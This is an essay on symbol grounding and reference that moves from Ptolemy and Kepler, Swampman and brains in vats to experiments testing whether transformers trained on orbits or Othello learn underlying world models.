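Armstrong's answer works fairly well for Mars. If "deferent" means Mars's orbit and "epicycle" means the effect of Earth's motion, most of what the simple model implies about where to look for Mars is true. But the same translation fails for Venus and Mercury. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 6* (2025) explains that an inner planet's epicycle corresponds to the planet's own orbit, and its deferent to the Sun's apparent path around Earth. The epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all correspond to the effect of Earth's motion, so someone who believed Ptolemy would be wrong about how many motions there are as well as what to call them.

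The two systems also disagree about distances. Díez, Recio and Carman (2022), in *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?*, describe how Ptolemy, in a later book, stacked the planets so that each one's farthest point from Earth is the next one's nearest. He placed Venus closer to Earth than the Sun is, where it could never look almost full, but in 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that it sometimes does.

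Ptolemy's mistaken model therefore doesn't always predict correctly. Later in the exchange, Armstrong said he was content for symbols to be grounded in everything we could observe, which must include the view through a telescope. His claim survives the example, but only because it requires much more accuracy than any astronomer has had. The example does refute the idea that if a model has predicted well so far, all its symbols must be grounded.

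### A circle for every wobble

The commenter was right about the mathematics of adding epicycles. *A primer on Fourier Series* (2025) writes a planet's position at time t as a sum of circular motions:

z(t) = R₀e^(iω₀t) + R₁e^(iω₁t) + R₂e^(iω₂t) + …

Each term is a circle with radius R and turning speed ω. The first is the deferent, the second an epicycle, the third an epicycle on that epicycle, and so on. When the motion repeats, the sum is called a Fourier series, and with enough terms it can approximate any continuous repeating path as closely as desired. For example, two circles of equal size that turn in opposite directions at the same speed add up to movement back and forth along a straight line. Gallavotti shows that the method also covers motions that combine several periods.

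Every new circle gives the astronomer a size, a speed and a starting position to adjust. Enough circles would also have fitted a planet that travelled around a square, so their fit to Mars is very little evidence of how Mars moves. Díez and colleagues imagine an astronomer called Ptourier, who believes that a force in the form of a Fourier series drives the planets. Ptourier could match Kepler's predictions, and a mathematician could convert one description into the other, but this would be no reason to believe in the force.

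Counting circles isn't a reliable test of ontology either. *From the epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's ellipse* reports that Copernicus's early *Commentariolus* puts the Sun near the centre and still uses seven circles for Mercury, five each for Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, four for the Moon and three for Earth. The total is 34, compared with the 43 basic circular motions that Gallavotti attributes to Ptolemy, and Copernicus later had to add more. A Sun-centred model without epicycles would have been much simpler, but according to *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), it would have predicted worse than the best model of the time. This supports the commenter, because astronomers who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the better ontology.

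Ptolemy himself didn't improve his model of Mars by piling up epicycles. He moved Earth away from the centre of the deferent and made the epicycle's centre travel at a steady rate as seen from a point on the opposite side, called the equant. Kepler later replaced the circle with an ellipse and the equant with a law about areas. To compare the two rules, we can apply both to Mars's path around the Sun. Let ℓ be an angle that grows steadily with time, measured from the planet's farthest point, and let e be the eccentricity, which is about 0.093 for Mars. Gallavotti gives the planet's direction from the Sun, leaving out smaller terms, as:

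- Kepler: ℓ − 2e sin ℓ + (5/4)e² sin 2ℓ
- Equant: ℓ − 2e sin ℓ + e² sin 2ℓ

The difference is (1/4)e² sin 2ℓ, which for Mars is at most about seven minutes of arc. Kepler put his own improvement at eight minutes. The equant was accurate because it closely approximates how planets speed up and slow down, so the flexibility of circles doesn't fully explain Ptolemy's success.

### Rival theories that nearly or always agree

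The commenter's next example was relativity. Newton's theory has absolute space and absolute time, which are the same for everyone, and Einstein's has neither. Yet the two theories make almost identical predictions for the planets. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun gradually moves around the Sun, and Newton's theory leaves about 43 arcseconds of this movement unexplained per century, an error that takes more than 8,000 years to reach one degree. Astronomers proposed an extra planet, Vulcan, to account for the discrepancy, but Einstein's theory explains it without one.

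A theory can therefore make predictions with only a small error and still be badly wrong about what exists. Newton's words for Mercury and the Sun certainly referred, and Putnam would say the same of "mass", while "absolute space" seems to refer to nothing. Accuracy is a property of the theory as a whole, so we can't use a figure such as 43 arcseconds to determine which of its symbols refer.

In that case an observation could still decide between the theories. Philosophers say that the evidence underdetermines a theory when it supports a rival equally well. Tycho Brahe held that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles Earth. His system and a corresponding Sun-centred one give the same relative positions for the Sun and planets at every moment. Astronomers eventually distinguished the two by observing the stars. A moving Earth should make nearby stars appear to shift slightly over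 the year, and astronomers measured such a shift in 1838.

No future measurement could do the same for the two original versions of quantum mechanics. The commenter had mentioned the duality of waves and particles, and Armstrong asked in reply whether the matrices of Heisenberg's version or the waves of Schrödinger's were real. Both versions predict the average result of a measurement from three ingredients: the system's initial state ψ, the quantity measured A, and a rule U for change over time. With † standing for a fixed mathematical operation, they calculate:

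(Uψ)†A(Uψ) = ψ†(U†AU)ψ

On the left, the state changes and the quantity stays fixed, as in wave mechanics. On the right, the reverse is true, as in matrix mechanics. The answers always agree because only the grouping differs.

Armstrong saw no use in debating which version's parts are real. That seems reasonable here, since an exact translation exists and physicists switch between the versions for convenience. He said the same about people who think germs are social constructs: if they expect to see the same things through a microscope, they just use different labels. The commenter had a better case on this point, because someone who thinks people constructed germs presumably denies that germs existed before people had the idea, which is a disagreement about the past. The commenter's last examples were sceptical scenarios, such as a life spent inside a simulation, where no experience could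 reveal the mistake.

### What does accuracy show?

The exchange conflates three increasingly strong claims: that a model's accuracy is evidence that its symbols are grounded, that accuracy is sufficient to ground them, and that being grounded consists in being accurate.

Philosophers of science have mostly debated the claim about evidence. Scientific realists, who think that successful theories are at least roughly true, often rely on the no-miracles argument. Alai (2021) states it in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*: it would be a miracle if false theories got so many novel and risky predictions right. The predictions must be novel because anyone can devise a false theory to fit facts they already know, as Ptolemy did.

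Laudan (1981) replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* with a list of once successful theories whose central terms, as far as we now know, referred to nothing. They include theories of phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought burning things gave off, and of the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Ancient astronomy comes first on the list, but Carman and Díez (2015) say in *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?* that philosophers had traditionally ignored it.

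Ptolemy made novel predictions. In his model, a planet can appear to turn back whichever way it moves around its epicycle. Díez and colleagues explain that Ptolemy chose the direction that fitted the planet's changes of speed. This choice put Mars closest to Earth at opposition, as in the table, so Mars should look brightest then, and it does. They argue from historical records that Ptolemy hadn't used the brightness to build the model.

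With structural realism, John Worrall tries to accept both the no-miracles argument and Laudan's list. He argues that a successful theory's structure, usually its equations, survives, but its account of what things are made of does not. Augustin Fresnel thought of light as vibrations in the ether when he worked out how much of it glass reflects. For light that hits ordinary glass head-on, his formula gives ((1.5 − 1)/(1.5 + 1))², or 4 per cent. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electric and magnetic fields gives the same formula, which physicists still use without assuming an ether.

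Díez and colleagues deny that the epicycle is another such case, though it looks like one. The speed that Ptolemy assigned to Mars on its epicycle belongs to Earth in Kepler's system, and they don't think a structure survives if its values now belong to different objects. The two systems do share the relative positions of the planets, but the observations already imply these, so any equally accurate successor would have to keep them. Their standard seems too strict for the simple model of Mars, where both systems contain the same two steps in a different order. But Newman's objection applies to whatever structure the systems share, because knowing that some motion repeats once a year doesn't tell us which body is moving.

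Accurate prediction therefore seems to be evidence of grounding, especially when it extends to things the model's makers didn't fit it to. But it is evidence that something in the model corresponds to something in the world, and doesn't establish which symbol corresponds to what.

The claim that accuracy is sufficient for grounding is harder to defend. A printed almanac can give the position of Mars for every night of the year as accurately as the theory its publishers used, but its symbols still get their meaning from readers. Armstrong could reply that an almanac doesn't learn from its mistakes. That is a good reason to treat it differently from a person, but it means that grounding depends partly on learning, not on accuracy alone.

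Grounding cannot consist in accuracy either, because symbols can refer in theories that predict badly. Laudan mentions eighteenth-century atomic theory, which did so poorly that most chemists abandoned it, although atoms exist. He also mentions Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents, which was unsuccessful for about thirty years before geologists accepted a modified version. Wegener's word for a continent presumably referred to continents all along.

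### What "phlogiston" and "epicycle" referred to

Phlogiston is also a problem for the commenter's alternative, that grounding is a matter of ontological correctness. The chemist Joseph Priestley produced the gas we call oxygen and found that it made his breathing feel light and easy. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it was air without phlogiston. Kyle Stanford's *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003) describes Philip Kitcher's proposal that we should judge each use of the phrase by what Priestley mainly intended. On this view, Priestley referred to oxygen when he meant the gas he had been breathing, but to nothing when he relied on the idea of a substance given off in burning.

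Other philosophers apply a single rule to every use of a term. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg hold that a term refers to whatever plays the causal role the theory gives it, so "ether" could have referred to the electromagnetic field. Stathis Psillos also requires the referent to fit the core of the theory's description of it. He concludes that "ether" referred and "phlogiston" didn't, because burning things give off nothing that fits. Stanford objects that Psillos can identify the core only with hindsight. Psillos leaves the mechanical medium out of the core, but Maxwell and his contemporaries insisted that light waves needed one.

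Stanford objects that Kitcher, like Hardin and Rosenberg, saves reference by giving up the claim that past theories described the world accurately, and so gives us no reason to trust the descriptions in today's theories. This is a serious problem for realists, but much less of one for an account of reference, which has to allow people to refer to things they are badly wrong about, as in Kripke's example of Gödel and the stolen proof. Priestley could talk about oxygen despite his mistaken ontology, so a symbol can be grounded even if its user is wrong about what exists.

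Kitcher's approach also gives the most believable answer for "epicycle". If an astronomer used the word for whatever makes Mars turn back, it referred to Earth's motion. There is little sign that Ptolemy used it this way. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 10* (2025) points out that he didn't think the epicycle represented the Sun's orbit, and he seems to have thought of his circles as physical parts of the heavens. When he worked out how much room Mars needed between the Sun and Jupiter, "epicycle" referred to nothing, although the ratio he gave it, 39.5 to 60, almost exactly matches the size of Earth's orbit relative to Mars's.

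## Napoleon and his duplicates: the same thoughts in different surroundings

Ptolemy and Kepler had different thoughts about the same planet. Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, considered the reverse case, in which the thoughts are the same and the surroundings differ. He described four thinkers:

1. Napoleon, who is at Waterloo, thinking and commanding his army.
2. A robot that has taken Napoleon's place at Waterloo, thinks as he did and gives the same orders.
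3. A virtual Napoleon, who commands virtual troops in a simulation of the battle.
4. A brain that forms by chance from the radiation of a black hole, lasts 24 hours, and happens to have exactly the thoughts Napoleon had at Waterloo.

Physicists call the last of these a Boltzmann brain. Matter in thermal equilibrium still fluctuates at random, and given enough time a fluctuation could produce a working brain with false memories. *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law* (Wolpert and two colleagues, 2025) examines arguments about whether our own memories could have arisen this way.

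All four thinkers have the same syntax. Suppose each has a thought that we would write as "Wellington is behind the ridge". (Napoleon's opponent, the Duke of Wellington, kept many of his troops hidden behind a ridge.) The thought has the same form and the same links to other thoughts in each case, but it may not be about the same man, or about anyone.

### Where Searle and Armstrong draw the line

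According to Armstrong, Searle would draw the line between Napoleon and the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Searle as saying that a program leaves out the brain's "biologically specific powers". He holds that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

The chance brain is harder to place on Searle's view than Armstrong's ordering suggests. If it consists of living neurons, it has whatever powers Napoleon's brain had. The philosopher Donald Davidson quotes Searle as saying that meanings are in the head because "there is nowhere else for them to be". If so, the chance brain, unlike the robot at Waterloo, presumably has meaningful thoughts.

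Armstrong attributes semantic understanding to the virtual Napoleon and the two before him, but not to the chance brain. The first three can predict what will happen if they send the cavalry forward, and then find out whether they were right. "Semantic understanding emerges from a correspondence with reality," Armstrong writes. The chance brain's predictions are wrong or meaningless, and something it has completely failed to model will soon destroy it. Armstrong adds that we connect it with Napoleon only because we have heard of him. If he had never existed, we might have no idea what the brain was thinking.

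Armstrong later made this standard more exact in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018). He defines a variable inside an agent as a symbol for something in a given set of environments if knowing the variable lets us predict that thing well in those environments. The robot's belief about the ridge helps us predict where Wellington's troops are at Waterloo, but the same belief doesn't help us predict anything near the black hole.

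The definition turns failures of understanding into errors we can observe, but it doesn't solve the distance problem. Armstrong says a thermostat really measures the current in its wire, because its internal state follows the current even when sunlight on the thermometer makes the temperature reading wrong. By the same reasoning, Napoleon's belief might be about the signals from his eyes. He can send out scouts when he distrusts his eyes, so his belief doesn't follow any single signal, but it presumably still follows the signals reaching his brain, taken together, more closely than it follows Wellington.

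### Is the chance brain thinking about Waterloo?

Armstrong called the chance brain "literally insane". One commenter disagreed, arguing that to have exactly Napoleon's thoughts, it must have started in the same state as his brain, happened to receive the same sensory data, and drawn the right conclusions from that data. The commenter compared it to a mathematician who reasons correctly about perfect circles, though no perfect circles exist. Another commenter replied that mathematicians mostly choose such idealisations because they help with reasoning about real circles.

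The first commenter seems right about the brain's sanity. Someone who believes that Wellington is behind the ridge and that the Prussians are coming can properly conclude that two armies are near, whoever the names stand for. But Putnam's permutations also leave every valid inference valid, so good reasoning can't show that the names stand for anyone.

A third commenter said that the brain is thinking about its own reality, the actual battle, and could just as well call us insane. That may fairly describe how things seem to the brain. But the virtual Napoleon has the same thoughts, and his, if they are about anyone, may well be about a virtual general. Nothing inside the chance brain connects it to the duke rather than to the simulated general.

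In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020), Armstrong contrasts the Linear A encyclopaedia, which a short key can unlock, with random signs, which no short key can. The chance brain is an odd case because it arose at random, yet the very short key "read this as Napoleon" would unlock true facts about 1815. The key works only because Armstrong selected the one chance brain that matches Napoleon from an enormous number that don't, which nobody could do without already knowing what Napoleon thought. With a recording of Napoleon's brain, we could rely on the key without checking the contents, because Napoleon caused them. This suggests a symbol's history matters as well as its fit.

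### Swampman

The chance brain lacks both a history and suitable surroundings. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson imagines a creature that lacks only the history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and no one notices a difference.

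Davidson holds that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that he doesn't mean anything by "house", because he didn't learn the sound in circumstances that would give it a meaning. By Armstrong's standard, however, Swampman's symbols seem well grounded as soon as he leaves the swamp, because he can predict what is behind the front door.

| Thinker | Has a living brain | Has past contact with what the thoughts seem to be about | Makes successful predictions |
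|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot | No | Depends on how it was built | Yes |
| Virtual Napoleon | No | Depends on how it was built | Yes, in the simulation |
| Chance brain | Yes, if it consists of neurons | No | No |
| Swampman | Yes | No | Yes |

Davidson explains in a footnote that he isn't denying thought to everything that arises by accident or that people build. Swampman "simply needs time in which to acquire a causal history". After a week with a new neighbour, he could presumably think about that neighbour, but his apparent memories of Davidson's childhood would still be about nothing.

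Some causal theories require less history. Under Fodor's 1990 conditions, Swampman's "horse" could mean *horse* once both a horse and a non-horse, such as a cow on a dark night, had triggered it. The laws connecting horses with the symbol would apply to his brain as they did to Davidson's.

Millikan had imagined a similar double in 1984. In *On Swampkinds*, she accepts that Swampman "thinks not at all", mainly because he has no evolutionary history. His brain has no function, so he can't use it correctly or incorrectly. If it would make good soup for cannibals, thinking is no more its function than making soup is.

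Millikan argues that this dispute concerns what a science of psychology can cover, not just the word "thinking". Sciences study groups whose members are alike for a reason. Humans are alike because they inherited copies of the same genes and because selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Swampman resembles other humans only because he duplicates one of them, Davidson. We can predict that Swampman salivates only by first predicting that Davidson does.

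That is a good reason to exclude Swampman from the human species, but a weaker one to deny him thoughts. A friend who hadn't heard about the lightning would still predict his behaviour correctly by assuming he had beliefs. Millikan could reply that the friend is relying on Swampman's resemblance to Davidson. But that resemblance includes everything in the brain that produces behaviour, so the friend's success would hardly be luck.

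Papineau, who also appeals to selection, argued in 2001 that an imaginary creature can't refute teleosemantics, because it is a theory of what beliefs actually are, as chemistry is a theory of what water actually is. Nanay's account leaves history out of functions, so it implies that Swampman has thoughts immediately. On Buckner's theory, whether Swampman has thoughts would depend on which errors he is now disposed to correct. Counting learning as selection would let Swampman acquire content gradually, as he does on Davidson's view, but Millikan thinks that evolutionary history is needed to determine how learning fixes reference.

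Papineau's reply seems reasonable for a creature that will almost certainly never exist. It also means we should judge machines people might build by their actual histories. If engineers copied the robot's memories from Napoleon, a causal chain leads from its "Wellington" to the duke, much like the chain of speakers that links a name to its bearer.

### A brain that has always been in a vat

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam asked what words would refer to if the surroundings had always been an illusion. He imagined a universe in which every thinking creature is a brain in a vat. A computer gives the brains a shared hallucination of an ordinary world. No scientist set this up, and the brains have never had any other life. Putnam argued that we can know we are not such brains. One way to set out the argument is:

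1. A word refers to a kind of thing only if its use has the right causal connection with things of that kind.
2. The word "vat", as a lifelong brain in a vat uses it, has no such connection with vats.
3. So the brain's word doesn't refer to vats. At most it refers to vats in the hallucination, or to whatever in the computer produces them.
4. So the brain's sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false, since the brain is not in one of those hallucinated vats.
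5. My word "vat" refers to vats.
6. So I am not a lifelong brain in a vat.

Putnam supports the first premise with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has no connection to him, and Putnam thinks that words and images in the mind also need a connection to what they refer to. One objection to the second premise is that the vat keeps the brain alive and so helps cause everything it thinks. Putnam replies that this connection is the same for all the brain's words, so it can't explain why "vat" in particular would refer to vats.

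The fifth premise causes more trouble, though it sounds trivial. The brain can also truly say "my word 'vat' refers to vats", since both uses of "vat" mean the same thing in its language. It could therefore follow the whole argument to the conclusion "I am not a brain in a vat", which would be true in its language even though it was floating in one. Putnam seems to have shown that this sentence is true when said in either situation, which doesn't tell us which situation we are in. The argument also doesn't apply to someone whose brain went into a vat last night, because that person's words would still have their old referents.

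Davidson describes a similar worry about semantic externalism in general. If surroundings determine what thoughts are about, our beliefs may be mostly true, but we may not know what we believe. He calls this "a transposed image of Cartesian skepticism" and thinks it rests on a mistake. A sunburn is a condition of the skin, although only the sun can cause one. A belief can likewise be a state of the person who has it, even if we identify it partly by its causes.

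Tyler Burge replied more directly in 1988. When someone thinks "I am thinking about a vat", that thought includes the thought about the vat, so the same causes determine the content of both. This keeps the brain from misreporting its own thoughts, but the brain still can't find out by reflection whether they are about containers or parts of a computer.

### Can a virtual general be a referent?

Armstrong grounds the virtual Napoleon's symbols in the simulation. One commenter objected that the simulation contains nothing for them to refer to, because virtual reality, like a novel, only represents things. Armstrong answered that a player of the computer game *StarCraft 2* has a perfectly good symbol for one of its spaceships. The commenter replied that we would then have to say that Santa Claus and unicorns exist. We understand the name "Santa Claus" well enough to say what colour his coat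 is, but no one fits the description, so the name has no referent.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) and *Reality+* (2022) that people who had spent their whole lives in a simulation would be right about most things. Their tables would exist and be made of atoms, and the atoms would be made of bits in a computer. Learning this would be like learning that solid tables are mostly empty space, which is no reason to stop believing in tables. Chalmers accepts Putnam's point that such people's words refer to things in their own surroundings, and adds that these digital things are real.

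This makes the comparison with Santa Claus less convincing. The virtual Wellington is a changing pattern of data that makes the virtual Napoleon see red coats on the ridge, and it can defeat him whatever he believes. Santa Claus has never affected anyone, although stories about him have. A causal account can therefore count the virtual general as a referent, even if "Wellington" then refers to data instead of a man.

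But what the virtual Napoleon's words refer to depends on his past. If he has always lived in the simulation, Chalmers's view applies. If programmers copied his memories from the real Napoleon on the eve of the battle, his name "Wellington" is connected to the duke through its history and to the simulation's data through its present use. At first he would presumably be mistaking the virtual general for the real one, but after some years the name might come to refer to the virtual one, much as "Madagascar" changed its referent. Even on Chalmers's view, some of the virtual Napoleon's beliefs may be false. For example, his belief that his soldiers are afraid is false if the program moves them around without giving them minds.

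The commenter also objected that a machine that grounded its symbols in a simulated world could run the simulation inside itself, and would then have grounded symbols without any contact with the outside world. But a referent can be inside the thinker, since people can refer to their own kidneys. Reference seems to depend on whether events in the simulation can show that the machine is wrong. If they can, the machine could refer to simulated hamburgers, but it would still have no symbol for the hamburgers people eat.

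### A program that reports happiness

Armstrong used Napoleon to prepare an argument in ethics. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* defines hedonium as an arrangement of the universe's resources that produces as much pleasurable experience as possible, and credits the term to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. The idea is to find the happiest possible state and fill the universe with efficient copies of it.

Armstrong starts with a deliberately naive example, a program that keeps a number called "My_happiness" at its maximum and endlessly repeats "I have ultimate happiness!" Suppose the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings. The program would run exactly as before, but we would have to describe it as suffering as much as possible. A change in English can't make the program suffer, so its labels can't be what makes it happy.

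Armstrong concludes that the way real hedonium works would have to determine what its symbols mean, whatever anyone calls them. If its happiness involved a memory, an outside analyst should be able to recognise the memory even if it was labelled "spatula" in the program. The program would therefore have to store and retrieve many memories each time it ran. A symbol for expectation would need to be sometimes right and sometimes wrong, which is impossible if every copy runs identically and always gets the same result. Armstrong expects the smallest program that meets these demands to be much larger than people assume. It would look more like a population of very happy agents living varied lives than like pure happiness.

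### Does feeling need a referent?

A commenter objected that Armstrong was discussing meaning and intelligence, whereas happiness concerns experience. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, for example, says that a representation becomes conscious when a system can use it to direct attention, thought and action, and experiences it as happening now and as part of a world. These conditions mostly concern how a system is organised, so the chance brain might meet them. It could then feel any headache Napoleon had without being able to think about Wellington.

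The commenter added that an animal might be as happy as a person. Armstrong replied that either hedonium has to be more complex than people expect or happiness doesn't require a high-level agent. He argued for the first, and put the minimum complexity above the human level, because a mind also needs rich enough interaction with its environment to ground it as a mind. Thinking about the world may require all this, but his argument doesn't show that feeling pleasure does. Another commenter pointed out that stimulating human brains directly could presumably produce a great deal of pleasure with few worthwhile experiences. Armstrong asked in what sense people who never used their memories or had any other experiences would still be human. That may be a good reason not to want such a life, but it doesn't show that these people would feel no pleasure.

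Some philosophers think that experience depends on things outside the brain. Dretske held that what an experience feels like is determined by what it represents, and accepted in 1995 that Swampman would feel nothing. Others argue that ordinary brains are conscious and their chance duplicates aren't, partly because this would stop Boltzmann brains from raising doubts about our own situation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also separates Boltzmann brains from ordinary ones, but for a reason unrelated to reference: he suggests that consciousness may require irreversible physical processes. Dretske's conclusion is hard to believe about pain. If Swampman burned his hand, he would scream and pull it away, and his nerves would do everything Davidson's would have done.

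The disagreement matters most for what Nick Bostrom calls mind crimes, in which an AI simulates people to predict their behavior and the simulated people suffer. Armstrong thinks an AI could avoid this if its predictions used "suffering" only as a label that we could safely redefine. That seems right if the prediction is a sentence such as "She is in pain." If the AI instead simulates the person's nervous system in detail, redefining the labels may not change what the simulation feels.

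## A neural network that predicts planetary orbits

Kepler could predict where Mars would be without knowing what kept it in orbit. Newton's law of gravitation later explained Kepler's ellipses, along with tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. The argument over Ptolemy's epicycles was about what a successful model represents. Here researchers can test this directly, because they built both the model and the world it predicts.

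Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded every body's position at intervals of either a week or six months and rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each sequence from the earlier ones. The network had 109 million adjustable parameters and received only positions, not masses, speeds or forces.

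The network's predictions for solar systems it had not trained on had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating a planet's last position. When it continued an orbit for 100 steps using its own predictions, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### Five laws of gravity

According to Newton, the force between a star and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network, or trained it further, to output this force instead of the next position. They first used the planets of our solar system and gave the network the correct force at 1 per cent of the points. It predicted the force poorly at the rest.

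They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find out what law its answers implied, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples and got a different formula each time.

| Sample | Formula fitted to the network's answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
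| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't even contain the distance. For comparison, the team gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple program that based its output on the two most similar stored cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that output in all five samples.

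Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This wording is slightly misleading, because all five sets of answers came from one fine-tuned network, and the samples came from the same test data. The network had a single way of turning positions into forces, and the program found five bad summaries of it. The comparison does show that the method could have found a simple law if the network's answers had followed one.

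When a star is far heavier than its planet, a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same orbit, so the network could infer almost nothing about the planet's mass from the positions. This probably made the second test harder, although the team supplied two correct forces from each test system. But it can't explain the result of the first test, because a planet's mass doesn't affect the direction of the force, and the team had rescaled the forces for each planet. The team also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements around each other do reveal their masses. The resulting formula, m₁/e^r, was simpler but still wrong.

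The team also tried a small version of the test on three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from a solar system and ten values of the force, with no hint that these were forces, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. These models could certainly state Newton's law if asked, so a model can fail to apply a law that it can put into words.

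### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways and not others when the examples leave the choice open. Their inductive bias probe checks whether a network generalises as it would if it divided the world up in a particular way. In its simplest form, it has five steps:

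1. Choose a set of states that the world could be in, and work out which state each input leads to.
2. Flip a coin for each state to decide whether its answer is 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 inputs and their answers.
4. Record the copy's answers to other inputs.
5. Repeat with new coin flips until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

The probe then compares the network's answers for pairs of inputs. The answers should be the same when two inputs lead to the same state, and should often differ when they lead to different states. The probe needs the second measure because a network can score perfectly on the first by giving every input the same answer.

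MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* gives Vafa's picture of the simplest case, a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". Suppose there are four pads and the frog starts on the first. We can compare four sequences of calls:

- A: right (pad 2)
- B: right, right, left (pad 2)
- C: right, right (pad 3)
- D: right, right, stay (pad 3)

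The table shows made-up answers from three networks in four rounds of coin flips. One network tracks the pad, another tracks only which calls are possible next, and the third tracks only the last call. All three calls are possible from both pad 2 and pad 3, so the second network can't tell the sequences apart.

| Coin flips | Tracks the pad (A B C D) | Tracks possible calls (A B C D) | Tracks the last call (A B C D) |
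|---|---|---|---|
| Pad 2 = 0, pad 3 = 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Pad 2 = 0, pad 3 = 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 1 |
| Pad 2 = 1, pad 3 = 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Pad 2 = 1, pad 3 = 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Same pad, same answer | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Different pads, different answers | 8 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

Even the ideal network gives different answers for different pads only half the time, because two coins often land the same way. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the measures so that a perfect score on each is 1.

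In Newton's theory, the state of an orbiting system consists of its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so the team replaced the coin flips with random weighted sums of the state's six numbers. They also measured how close the network's answers were instead of whether they were equal. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

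### Othello boards

The networks did well when the frog's world had only two or three pads, but their scores fell as the team added more. With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 for giving the same answer to the same state and 0.68 for distinguishing states, though the call it rated most likely was always a possible one. The best of the other four types of network scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The team also used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips them to their colour, and every move must flip at least one disc. The networks trained on 20 million games, each given only as a list of squares. After training, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. The state here is the whole board. The table compares the trained transformer with an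 identical one that learned the new tasks from scratch.

| Test | From scratch | After training on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same answer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Different boards, different answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which player has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

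Learning Othello brought the transformer no closer to using the board, by the probe's two measures. But it greatly improved the transformer's performance on the other three questions, which all depend on the board. Vafa and colleagues emphasise that networks with better probe scores tended to do better on these questions, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. That pattern holds across the different types of network, but not when the transformer is compared before and after learning Othello.

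This may be because coin flips don't depend on how similar two boards are. If someone has seen the answers for only 100 positions and then sees a board that differs from one of them by a single disc, they can reasonably guess that the answer is the same. The probe's second measure counts that guess as a failure to tell the boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues proposed and tested another explanation. Two different boards can allow the same moves, just as pads 2 and 3 do for the frog, and a network that only has to predict legal moves might group such boards together. The transformer scored 0.46 for distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. All the other networks showed the same pattern. When the team fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the right set of moves.

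### The board inside the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) had earlier found a representation of the board inside such a network. In *Emergent World Representations*, they trained a smaller transformer on 20 million random games, then trained separate classifiers to work out what was on each square from the transformer's internal activity. Their best classifiers were wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for classifiers trained on the activity of an untrained transformer.

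A classifier might find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues edited the network's internal activity until the classifier's output showed a different colour on one square. If the network relies on this internal board, its predictions should then match the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions differed from those moves by 2.68 squares on average without the edit and by 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well for boards that could never occur in a real game.

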